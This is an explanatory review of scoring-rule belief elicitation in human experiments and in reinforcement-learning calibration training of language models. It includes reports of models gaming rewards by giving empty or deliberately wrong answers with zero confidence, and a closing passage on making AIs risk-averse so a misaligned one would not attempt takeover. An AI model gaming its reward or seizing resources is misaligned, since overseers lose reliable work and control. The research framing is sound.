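- In the Description treatment, they read the rule in words, without the resulting chances. The computer draws two random numbers. A student wins if the urn is red and the report is above the smaller number, or if the urn is blue and the report is below the larger one. This is mathematically the same as the binarized quadratic rule.

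Danz and colleagues call a report false if it differs at all from the probability the student had just read. The last three columns of the table cover only the rounds in which that probability was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%.

| Treatment | False reports, all rounds | False reports, probabilities other than 50% | Moved toward 50% | Moved toward the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
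| Calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| No Information | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

The rate of false reports roughly doubled when students knew the payments. Half of the students in the No Information treatment reported honestly in all ten rounds, but only 15% did so in the Information treatment. False reports missed the true probability by an average of 17 percentage points. Most of the additional false reports lay between the true probability and 50%. Risk aversion also moves reports toward 50% under the ordinary quadratic rule.

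Results from the Feedback treatment support only part of this account. False reports became more common as students saw what their reports had earned, so learning about the payments seemed to reduce honesty. But most of the additional false reports erred toward the nearer extreme. Perhaps some students learned from a lucky round that bolder reports win more often.

Information also changed the reports students made after seeing balls from the urn, when they had to work out the probability themselves. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, 11.6% of reports in the Information treatment were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% in the No Information treatment.

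Danz and colleagues then ran a test that didn't ask people for a belief. They showed 162 people 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket. The tickets' chances of winning were those that the binarized rule attaches to reports of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. People knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% or 30%, and chose the pair they liked best. When the probability was 20%, 51% of them chose a pair more cautious than the one with the highest overall chance of winning, and 20% chose a more extreme pair, so at most 30% can have chosen the best pair. When the probability was 30%, at most 43% can have done so. Unlike the students in the main experiment, these people didn't read that one option was best.

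### A changed finding about gender and competition

Distorted reports can change the conclusions of research that relies on them. Niederle and Vesterlund found in 2007 that men chose to compete in tournaments more often than women who performed equally well, partly because the men were more confident. Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with students from the University of California, Santa Barbara. The students added numbers and chose between a fixed rate for each correct sum and a tournament that paid only the best of four. They then reported their probabilities of ranking first, second, third and fourth, and the binarized rule used these reports to set their chance of winning $4. Of the 142 students in the analysis, 68 saw how their reports affected that chance and 74 did not.

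Among the 74 students without this information, women rated their chance of ranking first 15 points lower than men with similar results did. Women were also 26 points less likely to enter the tournament, a gap that fell to 15 points when Danz and colleagues accounted for confidence. Both results match the original study. Among the 68 informed students, the gap in confidence was only 4 points and not significant. The gap in tournament entry was 36 points, and 38 after accounting for confidence. A researcher who had data only from the informed students would conclude that confidence does not explain why fewer women compete.

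Danz and colleagues attribute the change to hedging. The uninformed men gave less even probabilities than the women, so hedging could change the men's reports more. This explanation fits the other results, but the groups were small. The two estimates of the confidence gap differ by 11 points, with a standard error of about 8 (calculated for this report), so chance alone could have produced the difference.

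### Replications and conflicting evidence

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias toward 50%. Their result makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but can't show whether other people in another laboratory would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered an experiment in which new participants would predict UK National Lottery results. He planned to recruit 140 people at a conference but recruited only eight.

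Healy and Kagel collected new data, and their slides report very different results. They found very little misreporting under the binarized rule on easy questions, and they attribute the misreporting on hard ones to confusion and mistakes. Participants could discuss their answers in a chat, and the messages contained very little evidence of deliberate manipulation. When Healy and Kagel repeated the experiment of Danz and colleagues, the results depended on the design of the screen. If that finding holds, the 52.8% rate of false reports may be due as much to a slider with two changing percentages beneath it as to the binarized rule.

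In earlier experiments, Hossain and Okui, like Harrison and colleagues, found that people who know the payments report better under lottery payment than under cash. Danz and colleagues found that people report better still if they don't know the payments. Both findings can be true if lottery payment removes only part of the distortion.

In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage honesty in practice. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon had a milder result, described in 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, that in online studies such methods do not always produce better data than simply asking.

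### Was risk aversion the right diagnosis?

When there is only one prize, risk aversion over money gives nobody a reason to hedge. If the probability of red is 80%, an honest report has a 96% chance of winning the $8 with a red urn and a 36% chance with a blue one, which is 84% overall. Hedging with a report of 50% makes the chance 75% with either urn, so the student is less likely to win the same $8 and still has a 25% chance of winning nothing.

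Some may hedge because they want a decent chance of winning whichever urn the computer picked. They treat the two chances like two payments, valuing each extra percentage point less than the one before. Several students described this kind of hedging in a questionnaire, and one attributed it to risk aversion. On this account, people do want insurance, as economists thought, but economists misjudged what they insure, so paying in chances only moves the hedging from money to chances.

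The size of the distortion doesn't fit this account well. Danz and colleagues estimate that reports moved 29% of the way to 50% when the true probability was 20% or 80%, but 15% of the way when it was 30% or 70%. According to a new calculation, if people valued chances as constant absolute or constant relative risk aversion describes, the proportional shift would be slightly larger at 70% than at 80%.

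Other students may combine the chances incorrectly. Someone who gives 96% and 36% equal weight gets an average of 66%, which is worse than the 75% from reporting 50%. Equal weighting makes 50% look like the best report whatever the true probability. One student wrote that keeping each chance at 75% was the best way to make money. People who make this mistake look risk-averse even if they don't dislike risk, so it would be wrong to diagnose them as risk-averse.

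The Calculator treatment gives a rough idea of how common the mistake is. When the true probability wasn't 50%, the calculator lowered the rate of false reports from 52.8% to 39.8%, and false reports were no longer more likely to move towards the centre than towards the nearer extreme. Danz and colleagues attribute about 25% of the false reports in the Information treatment to a failure to combine chances, 38% to the task itself (the share that remained without information) and 37% to other features of the payments. The 25% could be too low, because some students may have ignored or misunderstood the calculator. Students who did well on a test of careful reasoning benefited most from it.

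A third possibility is that honesty pays too little. Reporting 70% when the true probability is 80% lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, which is worth 8 cents on an $8 prize. Since the experimenters paid for only one in 15 reports, the expected loss was about half a cent.

Weak incentives alone can't explain the results. A false report reduced the expected reward by the same amount in the Information and No Information treatments, yet the rates of false reports differed greatly. Weak incentives also don't favour distortion in one direction over the other. But they let a slight wish to hedge, or a slight misreading of the screen, outweigh the reward for honesty. If that is the main problem, the size of the distortion is weak evidence of a person's risk attitude.

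Danz and colleagues measured risk attitudes separately and found that they didn't predict false reports, or reports closer to 50%, under the binarized rule or even under the ordinary quadratic rule, where risk aversion should matter. Information about the payments made reports worse under the quadratic rule too, raising the rate of false reports from 25.6% to 39.2% for probabilities other than 50%. These results suggest that much of the hedging economists had blamed on risk aversion has another cause, at least at small stakes, although a few choices among lotteries measure a person's risk attitude only roughly.

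In Armantier and Treich's experiment in Burkina Faso, reports became much less accurate when the payments were ten times as large. Curved utility over money predicts this result. If weak incentives were the cause, accuracy should have improved, because an error would lose the participant ten times as much money. If the cause were a failure to combine payments, accuracy should not have changed. Repeating the tenfold increase with a lottery prize would help to separate these causes, because a larger prize makes honesty more valuable without adding any curvature.

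The explanations also call for different remedies. A correction curve could correct for any of them, as long as the cause distorts reports on known and unknown probabilities equally. Hiding the payments worked well in the Pittsburgh laboratory, where only one of 60 students asked to see the details. But this approach depends on people trusting the experimenter's assurance that honesty is best, and Danz and colleagues are uneasy about relying on incentives that work only when nobody looks at them.

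One suggestion is to ask coarser questions with stronger incentives, such as whether a belief is above or below a threshold. A single step of Karni's mechanism does this for any threshold t by having the reporter choose between winning the prize if the event happens and winning it with probability t. If the reporter's credence is 80% and the threshold is 70%, choosing the 70% option lowers the chance of winning by ten percentage points, whereas reporting 70% under the binarized rule lowers it by one.

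## Experiments that train language models on scoring rules

Economists can't retrain their subjects, so they correct distorted reports or change the payments, but people who train language models can change the model itself. If training works as intended, rewarding a model with a proper scoring rule should gradually remove any hedging or exaggeration it began with. Several groups have tried this since 2025, and calibration has usually improved a great deal, at least on questions like those in the training data. But a common step in one popular training algorithm makes models report probabilities as a risk seeker would.

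### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is the quadratic score plus a point for a correct answer. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and had it write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

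The researchers trained one version of the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which the model must combine facts from two paragraphs hidden among irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained a second version on 15,000 maths problems. For comparison, they trained other copies with a reward for correctness alone.

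| Training data | Test data | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Maths | Three maths datasets | 0.26 | 0.10 | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Maths | Five other datasets | 0.49 | 0.25 | 52.5% | 50.9% |

The scoring rule removed most of the calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. It roughly halved the error on unfamiliar questions but left an average gap of 0.21, which is still large.

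The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty first, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

They also removed the point for a correct answer and trained a model on the quadratic score alone. The model soon learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its ECE and accuracy were both 0.

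With the logarithmic rule, one point for a correct answer isn't always enough to prevent this. An honest report with credence p has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). According to a new calculation, this is negative whenever p is between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns exactly 0, so a model with a credence in that range does better by answering wrongly on purpose.

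Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a toy task. The model received up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. Under the logarithmic reward, it nearly always gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Under the quadratic reward, it made valid predictions, with an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02. The logarithmic reward caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, where the model had an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07.

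### Training only the confidence

Another way to protect the answers is to keep them out of the training. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 answer a question and then rate its confidence from 0 to 10. They treated the answer as fixed and trained only the confidence rating. They used the logarithmic score as the reward and moved reports of 0 and 10 slightly inward so that no score was infinite.

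After training on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model's ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. Its confidence reports also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 0.59, barely better than chance, to 0.86.

The improvement carried over to some new subjects but not all. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 without any medical training. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, it rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293. Three of the four other models that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained had larger calibration errors after training on TriviaQA itself, between 0.09 and 0.15.

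ConfTuner, a 2025 method by Li, Xiong and colleagues, computes the average quadratic score over every confidence the model might state, weighted by the model's probability of stating each one. It then adjusts the model to improve that average, without sampling a confidence during training.

### An algorithm that drives reports to the extremes

Damani and colleagues used a modified form of GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares their rewards. GRPO gives each output an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it. The advantage is the output's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division, called group normalisation, is meant to keep the size of the training signal steady.

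Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested GRPO on events whose outcomes are partly random, rewarding reports with the logarithmic score. They compared standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, with three algorithms that don't: GRPO without that division, PPO, and RLOO. PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group.

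The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true rate of positive answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The "language model" was only a table of adjustable numbers that gave, for each category, the probability of stating each value from 0.01 to 0.99. The experimenters knew the true rates, so they knew exactly what an honest report would be.

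In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a real language model, predicted whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in laboratory experiments on human cells. The test questions were about genes the model had not seen in training.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial questions | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, artificial questions | Accuracy, gene experiments |
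|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

In the first experiment, standard GRPO moved the table's reports to 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and to 0.01 for every category below it. If the true rates are evenly spread, such reports miss them by 0.24 on average, which is almost exactly the ECE that Bereket and Leskovec observed. A trainer who monitored accuracy would not have noticed the problem, because accuracy here measures only whether a report is on the correct side of one half.

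In the gene experiment, the researchers deliberately continued GRPO training after the reward on held-out data had begun to fall, to see where the confidence reports would settle. Stopping when that reward peaked would probably have produced less distortion.

### How the division changes the best report

A tight group of reports shows why this happens. Suppose all the reports in a group are close to r, with a standard deviation of s, and they all face the same outcome. Under any smooth, strictly proper rule, raising the report slightly adds to the score at a rate of (1 − r)w if the claim is true and subtracts from it at a rate of rw if the claim is false. The positive number w depends on the rule and on r. (For the quadratic rule it is always 2.)

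Without the division, the average push on the report is

p(1 − r)w − (1 − p)rw = (p − r)w

This is zero only when r = p, so training settles on the honest report.

With the division, the spread of rewards in the group matters too. It is (1 − r)ws if the claim is true and rws if it is false. Dividing each term by its own spread leaves 1/s in the first case and −1/s in the second, so the average push becomes

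p/s − (1 − p)/s = (2p − 1)/s

The push does not depend on the report r. It is upward if p is above one half and downward if p is below one half, so no report between 0 and 1 is stable unless p is exactly one half.

Suppose a claim has a 0.7 probability of being true and a group of reports is near 0.7. Under the quadratic rule, raising a report by 0.01 gains about 0.006 if the claim is true and loses about 0.014 if it is false. These effects cancel on average because the claim is true more often than it is false. After the division, the gain and the loss are equally large, so the reports move on average toward whichever outcome is more common.

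In effect, the division multiplies the weight on the true outcome, relative to the false one, by r/(1 − r). Curved utility changes the best report through a similar factor. For a CARA reporter under the logarithmic rule, that factor is (r/(1 − r))^(−θ), which equals r/(1 − r) when θ = −1. GRPO therefore trains a model to report like a risk seeker with θ = −1, who claims certainty at every credence except one half.

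Under the quadratic rule, no single value of θ produces the same reports. A reporter would produce them with a different convex utility function, which assigns a utility of −d to a squared error of d². The division turns the squared distance back into the plain distance, and scoring by plain distance rewards claims of certainty.

This derivation is new, but it builds on the analysis by Bereket and Leskovec. They showed that, in large groups, the division gives the two outcomes different weights, and simulated the effect for the logarithmic and quadratic rules. In an appendix they suggested that other strictly proper rules would behave the same way because such rules are concave, but left the proof to others. The tight-group calculation supports their conclusion for groups of any size, but concavity isn't the reason, because the spherical score, another common proper rule, isn't concave everywhere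 and still gives the same ratio. The result depends instead on the fixed ratio of gains to losses that makes a rule proper.

The calculation doesn't apply to widely scattered reports. When the table in the first experiment was equally likely to state any number, the two spreads were equal and the division did no harm. In the simulations by Bereket and Leskovec, the bias appeared once the reports had gathered around the true probability, and the bias grew as the reports moved beyond that probability. Algorithms add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this helps only when the spread of rewards is about as small as the constant.

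Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. They prove that, in large groups, normalised training pushes the model towards distorted probabilities, which are the true probabilities each divided by the spread of scores that would result if that outcome occurred, then rescaled to add up to 1. With several outcomes, this can flatten the reported probabilities or shift them between outcomes, as well as exaggerate them. When Ye and colleagues trained a forecasting model on prediction-market questions, dividing by the spread of scores made its probabilities worse but hardly changed which outcome it gave the highest probability.

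Reports can look risk-seeking even when the reporter has no risk preference. The table of numbers in the first experiment had no preferences at all, and the distortion came from how the algorithm processed the rewards. Some trainers introduce such a distortion deliberately by using risk-sensitive objectives, but standard GRPO introduces it without the trainer intending it. Because the resulting reports always express certainty, no correction curve could undo the distortion afterwards.

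### Why the RLCR models stayed calibrated

The RLCR models avoided this problem because Damani and colleagues had removed the division. They say in an appendix that this might help the model learn from examples on which it is extremely miscalibrated. They credit the idea to *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, in which Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast real events. RLCR's success is therefore not evidence that standard GRPO is safe for training confidence reports.

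RLCR's task also differs from forecasting in that its 32 answers to one question can include both right and wrong ones, while all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome. When a group contains both, the algorithm divides the rewards of right and wrong answers by the same number. This leaves the balance between them unchanged, which would have given some protection.

But when a model gives the same answer every time, the whole group is right or wrong together, and the problem returns. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation would also give the confidence reports in such groups more influence on training. Suppose reports cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.5, mostly because of the point for correctness. In a group where every answer is right,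 it is about 0.05. By this report's own calculation, confidence reports in the second group would therefore have ten times as much influence.

A later replication may show this effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained their own version of RLCR on maths problems. Its confidence reports collapsed toward extreme values, while the original HotpotQA model used the whole scale. If the new version kept the division, which is part of GRPO as Ma and colleagues define it, the mechanism above would explain the difference. But they also used a different model and different data, which could explain it instead.

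### Extra terms in the reward

Some trainers add terms to the scoring rule to make training more stable or reports more cautious. These terms can also change which report has the highest expected score, and so make the model appear to have a risk attitude.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each step, the model stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Training reduced its ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12. One version of the reward combined the quadratic score with 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence. Hathidara added this bonus, which is largest at c = 0.5, to stop the reports from collapsing to 0 or 1.

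With the bonus, the best report for a credence of p is (p + 0.2)/1.4, so a model with a credence of 0.9 should report 0.79. A risk-averse reporter with the same credence and a θ of about 1.6 would also report 0.79 under the quadratic score alone. (These figures, and those for the next reward, are new calculations.) An observer who knew about the quadratic score but not the bonus might conclude that the model is risk-averse.

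*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has a similar effect. The model reports two numbers, its confidence in the answer and its confidence in the reasoning behind it. Its reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the gap between the two numbers when the answer is right, and with the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

If both parts of the penalty have a weight of 1 and the model chooses the two numbers that maximise its expected reward, it reports a confidence of p/(1 + p(1 − p)) in its answer, where p is its credence. It reports 0.83 when its credence is 0.9, and 0.58 when its credence is 0.7. The combined reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule for the answer, and it leads the model to understate every credence between 0 and 1.

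Lee and Lee report better calibration than RLCR. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on maths, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.22 to 0.18 on maths problems and from 0.20 to 0.16 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly on both. The model may have learned to notice flaws in its reasoning, as they intended. But the models they compared tended to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so a reward that lowers every report could reduce ECE without making the reports more honest.

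In offline tests on recorded attempts at an online shopping task, Hathidara also compared six confidence rewards, some of them not proper scoring rules. Their AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.88, with no clear differences. The training algorithm mattered more. With a reward for ranking the attempts correctly, plus the small bonus for reports near one half, RLOO reached 0.80 and 0.88 in two runs, while GRPO reached 0.61 and 0.68. These results measure how well the reports rank attempts, not whether they match the model's actual credences, because AUROC stays the same if every report moves toward one half and their order doesn't change.

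### Noisy outcomes

Training can also produce overconfident or erratic reports if it never finds the best report. Claims with a 0.7 probability of being true are scored as false in three cases out of ten, so the model has to learn the probability from many outcomes.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state a team's chance of winning during American football games. They found that rewarding each forecast against the final result failed because individual results were too noisy, and that the training signal also corrupted the model's written reasoning. They then rewarded forecasts against the share of past games that teams had won from similar positions, and prevented the training signal from changing the reasoning. After these changes, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market.

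Their change also mostly prevents curved utility from distorting reports. When a position's target is a fixed win rate of 0.7, the best report is 0.7 under any reward that falls with distance from the target, because luck no longer affects the score. Group normalisation becomes harmless for the same reason. However, the win rate is only an estimate, and the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that grouping positions by similarity still leaves some noise.

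Single outcomes don't always defeat training. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used them to train GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, on 7,076 questions about news events. They trained one version on each of five proper scoring rules, without group normalisation. On 965 new questions, the original model had an ECE of 0.110. All five trained versions did better:

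| Scoring rule used in training | ECE on new questions |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.043 |
| Beta(2,8), which emphasises low probabilities | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.054 |
| Quadratic | 0.057 |
| Beta(8,8), which emphasises probabilities near one half | 0.095 |

All five rules make the same report best in theory, but in practice they differ in how strongly they push a model toward it. Beta(8,8) is nearly flat away from one half, and only 28.5% of the test events happened, so it pushed only weakly on many of the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues ran the full comparison only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The rules would probably have differed less if they had kept the division, because it cancels w when the reports in a group are close together.

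### Accuracy and calibration in conflict

Ma and colleagues attribute some of the remaining overconfidence to a conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. They prove that the two training signals point in opposing directions when a model is overconfident and its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Making right answers more likely then raises the model's average confidence, while improving its calibration requires lowering it.

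The proof assumes that each complete response has a fixed confidence, so training can change the average confidence only by making some responses more or less likely. It also doesn't account for the reduction in overconfidence that comes with greater accuracy. A model that states its confidence separately can change that confidence without changing its answer, and Damani and colleagues prove that the best policy satisfies both goals. The conflict can therefore slow or misdirect training, but it doesn't make a dishonest report optimal.

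To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, applies the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration only to the confidence. On five maths benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. Trained with their version of RLCR, it had 56.5% and 0.139. With DCPO's rewards but without the separation, accuracy was 57.3% and ECE was 0.258.

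These results suggest that separating the signals helps, but they may overstate how much RLCR reduces accuracy. A model trained with GRPO for correctness alone scored 60.4% when it only had to answer and 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence. RLCR scored about one percentage point below the second figure.

DCPO's reward also distorts confidence reports. It penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is a weighted average of the answer's correctness and the share of correct answers in its group. Suppose the weights are equal and the model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, but can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Reporting the median target minimizes the expected absolute difference, so the model should state 0.85 instead of 0.7. Under the quadratic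 score, a risk seeker with a θ of about −1.3 would also report 0.85. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to accurate confidence, but their proof assumes a strictly proper rule, and their reward isn't one.

### Calibrated reports and credences

Bereket and Leskovec trained a table of numbers without group normalisation, and it reached an ECE of 0.002. The table had no beliefs, and training had only matched each category's number to its frequency. A language model could learn to do something similar with recognisable types of question.

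Damani and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.03 for the RLCR model on HotpotQA, which rules out the combination of accurate credences and a θ of 1. A model with both would report 0.69 when its credence was 0.9, and its ECE would be far higher. But a risk-averse model could still be well calibrated if its inflated credences happened to offset its hedging.

A low ECE can also be a coincidence. On CommonsenseQA, the models that Damani and colleagues tested were right about 90% of the time. The model trained only for correctness stated a confidence between 85% and 100% on every dataset, so it appeared well calibrated on CommonsenseQA.

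Damani and colleagues also checked whether the reports were consistent with one another. They sampled several answers to the same question, averaged the confidence reported for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. For RLCR, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on unfamiliar questions. The HotpotQA result adds little to the evidence from calibration, because if reports match how often each of the mutually exclusive answers is correct, they will add up to about 1 whatever the model believes. The totals above 1 could mean that the model's credences themselves add up to more than 1, or that its credences are consistent and it exaggerates them.

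Transfer to new subjects is better evidence that the reports depend on something the model represents about its own answers. The model that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained on general knowledge became much better calibrated on medical questions, and it could hardly have done this by memorising frequencies from its training data. They also trained a separate classifier to predict correctness from the model's activations. On the original questions, the classifier was about as well calibrated as the model's reports, with an ECE of 0.019, so the activations do contain information about whether the model's answers are right. But on the medical questions the classifier's ECE was 0.210, against 0.115 for the reports, so the two don't measure exactly the same thing, and neither is known to be the model's credence.

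## Tests of language models' risk attitudes and of whether they act on stated confidence

Calibrated reports alone can't show whether a model is risk-averse. Researchers can look for evidence by measuring its risk attitude in another task or checking whether it acts on the confidence it states.

### Caution in navigation, triage and investment

Someone who acts cautiously may think the situation is dangerous, or may simply dislike risk. To tell the two apart, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, asked 100 people and six models to rate danger from 0 to 100 and looked at how cautiously they acted at each rating. The three tasks were steering a drone across a grid in a hidden crosswind, assigning an urgency level to an invented patient, and dividing money among assets of low, medium and high volatility.

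Sun and colleagues sorted the actions into five categories, from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (5), and fitted a curve that gives the expected category at each danger rating. Their index of risk attitude is the average height of this curve.

They also gave each model the same situations 30 times. The table shows how much each model's danger ratings varied (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) and how often it took its most common action when its ratings were similar. Both figures are averages over the three tasks.

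| Model | Variation in danger ratings | Most common action at similar ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% |

Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive of the six in navigation and the most cautious in triage and investment. In triage, it took its most common action only 66% of the time. Leaving out a model after seeing the results makes agreement easier to find, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. If the orders were random, the chance that at least one group of five models would keep the same order in all three tasks is at most 1 in 2,400, by a new calculation.

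The models therefore seem to have stable habits, but the index describes how a danger rating translates into an action, not a utility curve over reward. It also depends on how a model uses the rating scale. If two models act identically but one rates a situation's danger at 40 and the other at 60, the second will look bolder at any given rating. If it always rates danger higher, it will look bolder in every task. In the drone task, the models rated the danger after the flight, so the rating may not be the belief that guided their steering.

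The triage task also penalised underestimating a patient's urgency more heavily than overestimating it, so even a risk-neutral agent should lean toward higher urgency ratings. The index can rank models, but nobody can convert it into a θ for predicting confidence reports.

### Fitting utility curves to choices

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between assets described only by an expected return and a standard deviation, such as a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. From these choices they estimated one coefficient of risk aversion for each model, a measure closer to the curvature in economic theory.

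A common rule values an asset at its expected return minus half the investor's risk-aversion coefficient times the variance. This matches constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) when returns are normally distributed. Under that rule, with the whole portfolio counted as one unit, an investor prefers the safer asset in the example if the coefficient is above about 4.7.

All twelve models were risk-averse, to differing degrees. They almost always preferred a higher return at the same risk, and they ranked assets consistently. But moving an option within the menu could change how strongly a model favoured it, and so could adding a third option clearly worse than one of the others. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this instability matters only when two options are nearly equal.

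A model's expected score barely changes when its reported confidence is slightly off from the honest report, so a change in presentation too small to alter a choice between portfolios could still change the report.

Buchanan and Foster required the models to answer with a single token (the unit of text a model produces at each step). This left no room for reasoning, which may explain some of the instability. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that reasoning models were insensitive to the order of the options and to whether the prompt described outcomes as gains or losses, while conversational models were sensitive to both.

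Some models may not have a utility curve to measure. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted many kinds of utility function, including CARA, to models' choices between lotteries, then checked how well the best one predicted further choices. Guessing would get half of them right. The best function predicted 94% of choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been trained to follow instructions, 70% for the original Llama-3.1-8B, and 60% for a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

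The best-fitting functions were often not concave, which fits poorly with the risk aversion that Buchanan and Foster found throughout. The two studies used different models and gambles, and Buchanan and Foster assumed the form of the utility function in advance. An estimate of θ is therefore of little use without evidence that a CARA curve predicts the model's choices.

Earlier fine-tuning seems to be one source of these attitudes. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made models more risk-averse. A 10% higher score for ethics reduced a model's appetite for risk by 2% to 8%.

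### Training a chosen risk attitude

Trainers can also set a risk attitude deliberately. Wang, Li and Chen picked a target utility function, used it to mark the better lottery in many pairs, and trained models on the marked pairs. This worked more reliably than prompting a model to be bold or cautious, which changed the direction of its choices but not by a controlled amount. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model toward several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely.

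In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) argue that developers should make AIs risk-averse about money and other resources, because such an AI, if misaligned, would prefer a likely modest payment to a risky attempt to seize far more. Developers could then afford to pay for its cooperation. For example, an AI with a constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) coefficient of 0.01 per dollar would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of taking over the universe.

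The same attitude would make the AI's scored reports less honest if the AI were paid for them in dollars. Under a quadratic rule that pays up to $100, a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar amounts to a θ of 1, so the AI would report a credence of 0.9 as 0.825.

Developers can safely train risk aversion only on small gambles, so it has to carry over to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes choices and tested it on astronomically large ones. The best training methods raised how often it chose the safe option from 2% to about 70%, which Zhang and colleagues consider too inconsistent for a failsafe.

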